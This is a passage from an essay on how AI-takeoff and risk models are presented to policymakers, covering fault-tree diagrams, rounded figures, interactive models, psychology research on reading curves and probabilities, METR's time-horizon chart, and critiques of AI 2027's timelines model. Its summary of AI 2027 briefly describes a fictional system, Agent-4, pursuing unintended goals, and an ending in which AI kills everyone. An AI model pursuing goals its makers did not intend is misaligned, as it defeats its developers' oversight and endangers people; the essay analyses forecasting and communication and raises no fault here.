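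An author can leave out numbers altogether, so that readers have none to misquote. ASI-PATH, which the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published in 2016, is a diagram, without numbers, of the ways a self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe. Part of it is a fault tree, which engineers use to trace how something like a power station could fail. The catastrophe is at the top and the events that could contribute to it are below, with an AND where all of them have to happen and an OR where any one is enough. The diagram also includes measures that might reduce the risk.

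An official can use a diagram like this to see whether a proposed measure blocks every route to the catastrophe or only one of them. But she has to check the small symbol at each join, which shows whether the catastrophe requires all of the joined events or any one of them. If three independent events each have a 10 per cent chance, the catastrophe has a chance of 0.1 per cent if it requires all three and about 27 per cent if it requires any one. An almost impossible event also gets a box as large as a nearly certain one, so the diagram doesn't show which route to block first.

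Chan and colleagues draw their feedback loop as a circle, which would be just as correct if r were 0.5 and progress faded. The drawing explains the mechanism well but is not evidence that the loop accelerates. Readers could easily miss this because a closed circle of arrows looks self-sustaining.

### Rounded figures and ranges

Most authors want to give numbers, and they can express doubt by using fewer digits. The main results of Forethought's simulation are four percentages (60, 40, 20 and 10), each rounded to one significant figure and marked as approximate. Davidson has explained that he wanted to avoid false precision. Rounding is better than printing 58.3 per cent, but "about 60" still suggests an error of perhaps five points either way. A slightly lower range for r reduces the chance of acceleration by about 15 points, and readers cannot tell from the rounding that the error could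 be that large.

Authors can show that a figure is illustrative by giving a range. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic has a range whose upper end is 70 times its lower end, so few readers will mistake the central figure for a measurement. Authors can also state only the cautious end of the range, in words. Chan and colleagues estimate the automated workforce at 2 million to 200 million researchers in their supplement, but in the main text they write only "at least millions", which is true anywhere in that range.

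### The tenfold figure and its footnote

They treated their other striking number differently. Their paper has several layers for different readers. An official gets a few pages of argument, the loop diagram and a list of recommendations. The equation and the 17-month calculation are in the supplementary materials, and the intervals for r are in the sixth of 16 endnotes. This arrangement lets a minister's adviser follow the argument without reading the equation, and lets an economist check every step.

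In the main text, Chan and colleagues project that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation, if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears. These conditions are incomplete, because the speed of the increase also depends on λ and on the length of the first doubling, both of which appear only in the supplement.

Where the intervals appear matters more. In the main text, Chan and colleagues give only the central estimates of r, say that the uncertainty is substantial, and refer readers to the note for the intervals. All the central estimates are above 1, and a hurried reader could mistake the spread between them for the margin of error. Officials who skip the note will not learn that the actual margins extend below 1 for two of the three subfields. The main text needed only one more sentence, saying that the data for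 two of the subfields are also compatible with fading progress.

Warnings can also weaken as a number passes from one paper to the next. Chan and colleagues took their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which argues that empirical work on the question has so far used flawed data and models. In their main text, they write that the finding relies on "limited data and stylized modeling assumptions". This is still a fair warning, and they placed it where officials will see it. But unlike "flawed", "limited" suggests that more data of the same kind would solve the problem. An official who condenses their paper into a page will have to shorten the warning again.

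### Models that readers can run

An interactive version of a model lets people change the inputs and see for themselves how much the results depend on them. GATE, a model of AI automation and economic growth from the research organisation Epoch AI, has one, as do Davidson's large 2023 model and his later model with Houlden.

Some specialists have made good use of Davidson's tools. One user of the 2023 model found a result that seemed counterintuitive, read the code to explain it, and wrote a critique that Davidson helped improve. A user of the later model developed a short verbal argument that ten years of progress within one year was unlikely. Davidson checked the argument and welcomed it because it let people discuss the result without the simulation.

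The later tool also helped to show how much one mistake mattered. Davidson and Houlden had listed the ways AI might learn more efficiently than the human brain, and added up the largest plausible gains to get 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They reduced this total to ten, partly because they might have counted some gains twice. A reader redid the sum and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum, kept ten for the main results, and ran the model again with 16 to see what would change.

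The chance of at least three years of progress within a year hardly changed. The chance of at least ten years rose from about 15 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the chance of 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10 per cent. The least dramatic headline result is therefore fairly robust to this input, but the more alarming ones are not, which the rounded percentages don't show.

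Interactive models have their own weaknesses. Users can normally change the inputs but not the equations, so someone who doubts that software quality is a single quantity can't change that assumption. A busy visitor may look only at the default result, which is just the author's preferred numbers presented more impressively. An official could also adjust the inputs until the model supports what her department already wants to do.

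Tabletop exercises let people explore a model without having to handle its inputs. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and decide what to do as AI advances. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries run war games to simulate an intelligence explosion, and cite Intelligence Rising as an example. Players learn that the outcome depends on their own and their rivals' choices, which is difficult to show with a curve. They are also unlikely to mistake the game for a forecast, especially if they hear that another group reached a different ending under the same rules.

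A game's organisers decide how fast AI advances and which actions are possible, and players may not notice how much these rules shape the game. If the rules make AI progress explosive, players learn what it might be like to govern during an explosion, but not whether one is likely. There is little evidence about what players learn. Facilitators have described what they saw in games of Intelligence Rising, but such observations cannot show whether players understood the subject better afterwards. Finding that out would require testing officials before the game and again some months later, along with a similar group who spent the same afternoon reading a briefing.

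### An argument over the word "exactly"

Davidson and Houlden used several of these devices in one paper, but a critic still thought casual readers would be misled. On an online forum where Davidson had posted a summary, the critic, who had read the paper carefully twice, objected that the model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified.

The main example was the limit on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden had guessed that fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning could make AI 3 to 30 times as efficient, and that better data could multiply efficiency by another 3 to 300. The critic asked why the upper figures were not in the thousands or millions, since nothing in the paper seemed to rule this out and known physical limits barely constrain it.

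Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because he had approached each input from as many angles as he could. But he conceded much of the example. For this part he had interviewed people about how large they guessed the gains might be, and had others review the results. He agreed that the figure for fundamental improvements was especially ungrounded. He had included it because a reviewer pointed out that such improvements were possible, and leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. He also accepted that the simulation probably understated the uncertainty, but he didn't see this as a flaw in the model, because the distance to the ceiling is very uncertain.

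The critic replied that they were worried about the paper's appearance of rigour, not the number of inputs. It had some 40 pages, a Monte Carlo simulation and standard models from economics, but half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. Many people badly want to know how a takeoff would go, and some of them might make important decisions differently if they knew. Most will not spend hours on the paper, and the critic expected them to greatly overestimate the evidence behind its headline. The critic thought Davidson had made this worse by presenting the paper as an account of "exactly" how big the explosion would be.

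Davidson pointed to the warnings he had already given. In the summary, he and Houlden called the model extremely basic, compared it to a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and wrote that they did not put much faith in the specific numbers. An earlier draft had more caveats and repeated them more often, but he cut back after reviewers told him this was excessive. He now thought he should have ignored the reviewers.

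He defended the mathematics, arguing that explicit equations make the reasoning transparent and let other people change the assumptions and build on the work. He thought that dropping the simulation would have made the predictions worse and left him less sure of what his own guesses implied.

He then removed "exactly" from the top of the paper. He had used the word to distinguish the paper from an earlier one, which argued that progress could accelerate but did not address how far it would go, and he suspected he had also been imitating the publicity for *AI 2027*. He also promised three new qualifiers. One, placed before the summary, warns that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results. The other two, about the ceiling, warn that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and that some of the gains could plausibly exceed even the upper figures.

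The two still disagreed about the ceiling. The critic saw no evidence for it in the paper, while Davidson listed five kinds, including the size of past efficiency gains in other technologies. Davidson also thought the paper had as much evidence as earlier work on takeoff by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and at least as many disclaimers.

Another participant raised a weakness that was not among the four limitations listed in the summary. They asked where automated researchers would find new training data, given that much recent progress had come from using up what was already on the internet. Davidson agreed that neglect of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses, and the participant replied that this greatly limited how much the model would change their views. Authors can list only the limitations they have thought of, so a long and candid list may make readers too confident that it is complete.

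Another objection was that a result is only as accurate as its least accurate input, so an informal guess might be better than a sophisticated calculation. I think most modellers would side with Davidson here, because working out what follows from rough inputs does not make those inputs less accurate.

The rerun with a higher ceiling also showed which results depended on that input, which an informal guess would not have done. But this does not address the first critic's concern about what readers would believe. A reader who would take "quite likely" as an opinion could take "about 60 per cent" from a simulation as a finding. Davidson accepted that even calling the work a paper could mislead people, because most papers are on much less speculative subjects. He edited the wording around the percentages but kept the percentages.

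The layout of Forethought's paper gives each side some support. The results begin on page 8 and the limitations on page 10, so readers of the results have a good chance of seeing the limitations too. But the detailed reasons for the inputs are on pages 14 to 28, which a casual reader is unlikely to reach.

### Checking the disclaimer against the rest of the document

A reader can test a disclaimer by checking whether the title, the headline number and the recommendations make the same kind of claim. Chan and colleagues' title begins with "What if", which suits a conditional projection. Forethought's title is a question about how quick and big an explosion would be, and the natural answer is a number. Sytsma's title softens "Quantifying" with "Potential", but his first chapter opens with the heading "Put a Number on It".

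Sytsma's headline number does not fit well with his disclaimer, because it is an average over many runs. Such an average describes what to expect only if the simulation draws each input about as often as it is likely to be true. Unlike a forecast, an illustration does not need such probabilities. He also calculates that benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk, to make up for the growth lost by staying with tools until 2045. An official could copy those figures into a cost-benefit analysis.

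He could have reported the result in a way that matched the disclaimer, for example by writing that in a model which assumes safe AI, and in which human population growth limits Tool World, the median gap was 2.6 points, with much larger gaps in some runs and a negative gap in about 2 per cent of runs. This is less memorable than "nearly four times larger", but a civil servant who copied it into a briefing would copy the main assumptions too.

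Davidson and Houlden's percentages are really forecasts rather than illustrations. A 60 per cent chance of three years' progress within one year, given full automation, is a conditional forecast, and Davidson accurately describes it as a best guess. He and Houlden add that they have little faith in the number, which warns readers that it could be badly wrong, but it is still a forecast. Calling it an illustration would be misleading, since it would excuse them from being judged on whether it comes true.

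They also conclude more firmly that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. This conclusion depends on the ceiling, the input they know least about. It may well be right, because it would fail in the way they describe only if the ceiling were 14 orders of magnitude above the top of their range. But "won't" is a confident word to use just after warning readers not to trust the exact numbers.

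A recommended measure should still make sense if the model has shown only that something is possible. The reporting rules that Chan and colleagues suggest pass this test easily, because they are fairly cheap and would be useful even if r turned out to be below 1. Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider limits on how far AI abilities can increase within a given period, which could be costly enough to fail the test. Their wording mostly reflects this difference, since they ask governments to prepare in advance and activate the measures as evidence emerges. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers to favour one company.

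However, they apply the word "urgently" to all their priorities. They do not put a probability on an intelligence explosion, so the urgency must come from the size of the stakes and their claim that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. Unlike the tenfold figure, this claim is a forecast, and it appears in the abstract without conditions. An official deciding whether to hurry should look first at the evidence for that forecast. The tenfold figure gives her a reason to care whether the forecast is right, but it does not help her judge when full automation will come.

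## How people read curves, numbers and stories about the future

An author who rounds a percentage or puts a warning beside it is guessing how readers will interpret it. Psychologists have tested such guesses for fifty years, mostly on members of the public and occasionally on officials. In the experiments described here, participants read about pollution, epidemics, unemployment and the climate. None of the experiments used a takeoff or misuse model, so applying the results to AI requires extrapolation, which is safer for some results than for others.

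### Steep curves

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a series that multiplied by about 2.7 every year (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) and asked for the value in the tenth year. If the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half of that.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) describe people as extending an exponential series by a constant factor but typically giving the exponent less than a fifth of its proper weight. An official who did this in the doubling sum would expect at most 1.6 doublings instead of eight, and jobs of about 24 hours instead of 2,048.

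*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports that earlier researchers found people misjudged exponential growth in abstract numbers and in duckweed spreading over a pond. They found the same error when they paid people to be accurate, and among people who were good at mathematics. People probably make this error about AI too.

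A low answer isn't always a mistake, though. Someone who doubts that pollution can rise 150-fold in five years may be showing good sense, and a takeoff sceptic who expects the doubling to slow is rejecting the premise rather than miscalculating. An author can distinguish disbelief from miscalculation by asking readers to work out the result under the stated assumption, then asking separately whether they believe the assumption.

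Lammers and colleagues tested whether correcting the arithmetic changes people's views on policy. They ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when coronavirus cases were rising very fast. In the first, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They understated the growth by 46 per cent. The error was larger among conservatives than among liberals.

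In the second study, a random half of the participants first read that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more. Either the warning about a common error or the new fact about the virus could explain these differences.

The third study removed this ambiguity. Everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them had to make the estimate in five steps of three days each. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who answered in one step, and they gave more support to distancing and a lockdown. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also found that short explanations reduced the error and raised approval of pandemic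 measures.

Taking an official through eight doublings one at a time will probably raise her estimate of the result, and perhaps her support for action. But it only helps her see what follows if the doubling continues. US Covid cases soon stopped doubling every three days, partly because people stayed at home, and a forecast that assumed another month of doubling at that rate would have been far too high.

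Presenting the same process as a decline may help too. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones, whether the series were shown as numbers or graphs. A modeller could try describing how fast the cost of a given AI ability falls instead of how fast ability rises.

Another option is to use a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same amount, so exponential growth becomes a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, and found that they extended straight ones precisely and with little bias. But a reader who misses the labels on a logarithmic axis sees steady progress. *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, an experiment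 with one group from the humanities and one from the formal sciences, confirms that either kind of axis can badly distort how people read a graph if it doesn't suit the context. Printing both versions takes half a page.

### Ranges and probability words

Many experts fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 members of the public and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

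In a typical version of the four online experiments, everyone read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, and the sentence had a small one. On the BBC website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same for COVID-19 statistics, from a survey experiment with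 10,519 people.

The experiments also showed that some ways of expressing uncertainty have little effect on readers. Putting "estimated" or "around" before a figure did not make people think it less certain, so the "about" in Forethought's "about 60 per cent" probably does little. People also did not see a figure as more uncertain when van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the range around it, but those ranges were narrow, at most about 10 per cent either side. Readers might still notice a range as wide as Righetti's for a deliberate epidemic.

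The experiments measured how much people trusted a number, not whether it deserved their trust, so they don't show that modellers should replace their verbal warnings with ranges. The unemployment figure came from a large official survey, so a way of admitting doubt that leaves trust almost intact suits the statisticians who publish it. Davidson and Houlden, by contrast, said they had little faith in their numbers. If that warning makes readers trust the numbers less, it has worked, whereas a neat range might make a guess look like a measurement. The experiments were also about present facts, which researchers could in principle check, and people may respond differently to doubts about the future.

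People also disagree about what words for probability mean. The IPCC gives such words fixed meanings, so that "virtually certain" means a probability above 99 per cent. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested these terms on members of the public in 24 countries. According to FERN's news report on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27 per cent of the 10,000 participants read the terms as the IPCC intended. With the numbers printed beside the words, the share rose to only 40 per cent.

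People took words for high probabilities to mean something lower than intended, and words for low probabilities to mean something higher. If this holds for AI, many readers will worry more than the author intended about a catastrophic attack described as "very unlikely", and less about one described as "very likely". Translation can add to the problem. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did.

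Officials may understand the terms better than the public does. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had raised a serious objection. This is weak evidence, because people who misread a phrase don't know they have anything to object to.

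### Detailed stories

A scenario describes events instead of giving numbers. Each added event makes the story easier to picture but less probable, because one more thing has to happen. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even professionals can judge a story to be more probable when an event is added.

At an international congress in 1982, 115 professional forecasters took part in an experiment. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. On average, the forecasters who read the longer story gave it a probability about three times as high, though both averages were below 1 per cent. This was a mistake, because a suspension that follows an invasion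 cannot be more probable than a suspension for any reason.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Perhaps those who read the short version didn't think of Poland, and so put the chance of a suspension too low. Someone who writes AI scenarios could fairly say that detail helps by showing readers a route they had overlooked. But a vivid route might raise their estimates just as much even if it adds almost nothing to the real probability.

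The result is probably more relevant to AI scenarios than most of the others here, because the subjects were professionals judging an unfamiliar political crisis. It appears to conflict with Carpenter and colleagues, who expect people to find a vague catastrophe less likely once they see every cause spelled out. The difference may arise because Carpenter and colleagues' underwriters would examine the causes and the chances to intervene, whereas the forecasters gave one probability for a whole story. An official reading a story about an attack could copy the underwriters by estimating the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiplying these together.

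### Which uncertainty a graph shows

A well-known IPCC graph shows how much the world might warm during this century. Each of its main coloured lines is based on a different course for society and its emissions, so the gaps between the lines depend largely on what people do. The shading around a line shows how far the climate models disagree, which reflects scientific uncertainty.

McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015), in *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, interviewed 43 people about this graph, including members of parliament, government administrators, journalists, academics and three climate scientists. Most could read a temperature off the axis, but only the climate scientists could clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Many of the others thought that each line was a different model, saw a great deal of uncertainty, and attributed all of it to the science. One Swiss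 MP concluded that nobody could model the climate with any accuracy. People also tended to pick the lowest line as the best outcome, although it showed an idealised case in which the air's composition stayed as it was in 2000.

The sample was a small group of volunteers, and McMahon and colleagues warn against generalising from it to policymakers. They also had no simpler graph for comparison, so they could not tell which feature caused the confusion. Still, the same confusion could arise with AI. Forethought's simulated runs differ because nobody knows the parameters, whereas the lines in a chart comparing takeoff with and without a limit on the speed of AI progress would differ because of a government's decision. If both charts show many coloured lines, a minister could mistake the effect of her own choice for the modellers' uncertainty. Labelling each line with the decision it assumes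 would make this less likely.

Readers may not notice that they have misunderstood. *The perils of counter-intuitive design in IPCC graphics*, by one of the researchers involved, describes a test in which decision-makers read two IPCC graphics. They mostly understood the intuitive one but drew the opposite of the intended conclusion from the counter-intuitive one, and were still confident that they had read it correctly. The article, which Carbon Brief first published, also cites research on public servants who thought they understood climate change better than they did. These officials tended to favour riskier policies, and their overconfidence influenced their choices more than their politics did. Asking officials what would happen to the curve if r fell below 1 is therefore a better test of a briefing than asking them whether it was clear.

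Officials who read a result correctly may still give it the wrong weight. The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to run experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers. They asked participants what they expected a development programme to achieve, showed them evaluation results, and asked again. Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad, and took too little account of how uncertain each result was.

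The neglect of uncertainty probably carries over to models of AI risk. An official who neglects uncertainty would respond almost as strongly to a central estimate of r above 1 even if the interval extended well below 1. It is less clear how the preference for good news would apply, because most people hope that a development programme works, but a minister might see rapid AI progress as a threat, an economic opportunity or both.

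### METR's time-horizon chart

The most famous chart of AI progress plots the time horizon, a measure like the one in the doubling sum. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the testing organisation METR, defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI system is expected to succeed with a given reliability. The headline version uses a reliability of 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

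METR (2026) explains the calculation in a note from March. Each AI system attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and s at 0.6, values chosen to come close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives these chances:

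| Time a human needs | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 100 hours | 22% |

A horizon of 12 hours is therefore not a limit on the length of task the system can complete. The system fails one time in five on tasks that would take a person little more than an hour, and succeeds on many that would take days. Even specialists obscure this when they describe the measure briefly. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first describes it as the longest task a model can complete, and only then explains the fitted curve.

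In January one of the original paper's main authors listed other misreadings in a note for METR (2026). The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and AI systems usually finish much faster. A manager cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. The figures also apply mostly to software and research tasks. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

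The note also argues that people overstate the chart's precision. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note says it is unclear whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. With so much uncertainty, a news story that ranks two models on a 20 per cent difference in their horizons is reporting measurement noise.

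METR's choices of method and tasks add to the doubt. The March note shows that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed also lowers the 12-hour estimate, to 9 hours, even though that would be a better performance. This happens because the system sometimes fails very easy tasks, and to fit those failures the curve has to slope gently, which stretches it further into the long tasks. A more flexible curve would help, but METR kept the simple one partly to keep the method easy to understand.

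The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. (AI wrote nearly all the code for this check.) METR's January note also expresses much more confidence in the long-run slope, and in the extrapolation that AI would reach month-long tasks in about 2030, than in the figure for any particular model.

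But a steady doubling time does not mean steady progress. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on a logarithmic axis. A reader who extends the line assumes that the next tenfold increase will be no harder than earlier ones.

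The chart is also weak evidence about work unlike its tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most real work and all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. This is a serious problem for anyone who extends the line to a year's work, as the doubling sum does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI and Google's internal data that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of the chart imply, and that the gap is growing. His evidence counts against those extrapolations more than against METR's measurements, though most readers probably look at the chart in order to extrapolate.

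In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some abilities remained exponential, but the systems did worse on work that needed judgement. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. According to the same summary, the original plot showed a doubling every four months, whereas the 2025 paper reported one every seven. A four-month doubling time gives a 64-fold increase over two years, compared with 11-fold for a seven-month one.

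## How AI 2027 and the 2026 intelligence explosion paper were received

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) extended the trend in METR's chart with a more elaborate curve to predict the year when AI will do a programmer's job, and built a story around the result. It was published on 3 April 2025. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, and the team had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. By the end of May, the vice president of the United States had apparently read it.

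AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more of its research. Chinese agents steal one of the systems in February 2027, and OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder" in March. Later that year, staff find signs that a newer system, Agent-4, is pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on and AI kills everyone. In the other they slow down, the president makes five trailing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, and humanity survives.

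Several research supplements support the story in AI 2027, including a timelines model, which estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, and a takeoff model, which estimates how much research speeds up after that. In the takeoff model, superhuman coders remove most of the delay in writing code for experiments, but people still have to wait for the experiments to run.

### How the timelines model works

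*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is the fullest public examination of the timelines model. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, read the code as well as the explanation. He or she describes a superhuman coder as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

The simpler of the model's two versions starts in 2025, when it assumes AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. Each forecaster then chooses the task length at which AI counts as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. The simulation calculates how long AI takes to reach that length, adds a few months for it to become cheap and fast enough, and shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research. It repeats this many times with different random inputs.

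The date depends heavily on how the length of task grows. Each forecaster gave a probability of roughly 40 per cent to a constant doubling time, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve on which every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve gives

time for n doublings = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total stays below 45 months for any n, so the length of task becomes infinite at 45 months. The 17-month takeoff calculation also adds up ever-shorter doublings, but there they shorten because AI does the research. Here the forecasters assume the shortening separately, then add the effect of AI's help with research.

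Leaving out that help and the extra few months, the two curves give these times:

| Task length at the start | Task length required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 6 weeks | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements for a superhuman coder differed by a factor of about 80. That difference shifts the arrival date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. The last row uses a deliberately absurd start of 15 nanoseconds. When a Reddit user tried that start in the full simulation, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

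### titotal's objections

titotal accepts that a formula which breaks down eventually can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but found little reason to choose this one. The forecasters had suggested that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week, because it requires fewer new skills. The critic doubted this, since an amateur can get through many week-long jobs by following tutorials, while a year-long job usually needs someone with experience. The forecasters also cited METR's finding that progress had sped up in 2024, but METR itself had warned that the increase might be a one-off.

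A third argument, which the forecasters dropped, was backwards. They had taken it as a sign of acceleration that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. But if companies held older models longer before release, the real gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, and recent progress was slower than it looked.

The part of the model that represents AI's help with research also fitted the past badly. When run backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was more than 60 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

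The critic's broadest objection was that METR's 11 data points could not support such a specific curve. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted those points about equally well. One implied that AI could complete infinitely long tasks by 2030, and the other implied that it could complete tasks of a few months. The critic then drew six curves, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data. Their predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

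The forecasters preferred the second version of the model, which begins with the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their explanation showed a curve fitted to past scores, which put this date between early 2026 and early 2027 with 80 per cent confidence. The simulation did not use that result, because Lifland had entered his own range, September 2025 to January 2031, which he said the fitted curve had informed. The critic called the explanation a falsehood, but apologised after noticing that it did list the forecasters' ranges. Most readers would still have assumed that the simulation used the fitted curve.

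The worst problem for readers who will never open the code was a graph on the team's website. The team also posted versions of it on social media as new AI systems came out, to show that the systems were close to the predicted line. The caption said that each doubling took 15 per cent less time than the last, but the model used 10 per cent. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that difference moves the point of infinite growth from 45 months to 30. No version of the model had produced the line. Lifland said it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and after comparing it with simulated runs that matched the story, he agreed that it was not representative. Readers who saw a new system land on the line and concluded that the model was doing well had therefore not compared the system with the model's actual output.

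### The authors' reply

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, thanked the critic, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors and promised corrections. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that nobody has data on all the factors that matter, so a model has to include some guesses or leave out factors that everyone agrees are important. They considered theirs the "least bad" model available, and thought that publishing it let other people find its faults, as the critic had done.

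Lifland also recalculated the result without the built-in shortening. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell considerably but stayed above 10 per cent. This is probably the team's best answer, because it shows that the possibility does not depend entirely on the curve, although much of the original probability did.

Other readers defended the model more generally. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that the critic sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, and objects to the word "bad" in the critique's title. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but argues that such models are still useful in practice. One reader asked which better model people should use when they have to make decisions. The critic advised looking for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. This is close to what Sarma and colleagues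 recommend to governments, and it has the same difficulty with expensive measures.

### Forecast, scenario or fiction

Kokotajlo has called the AI 2027 scenario one of many possible futures. In the introduction, he and his colleagues write that they find it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. On the website, they call the scenario their best guess and compare writing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They add that they are not recommending the events they describe and hope these will not happen.

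In the August 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He said a vague account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular hypothesis is unlikely.

Yet the team also presented themselves as forecasters. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say on the website that in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project. A good record helps readers judge whether to believe a forecast, but it would hardly matter if the story were only meant to show how something could happen.

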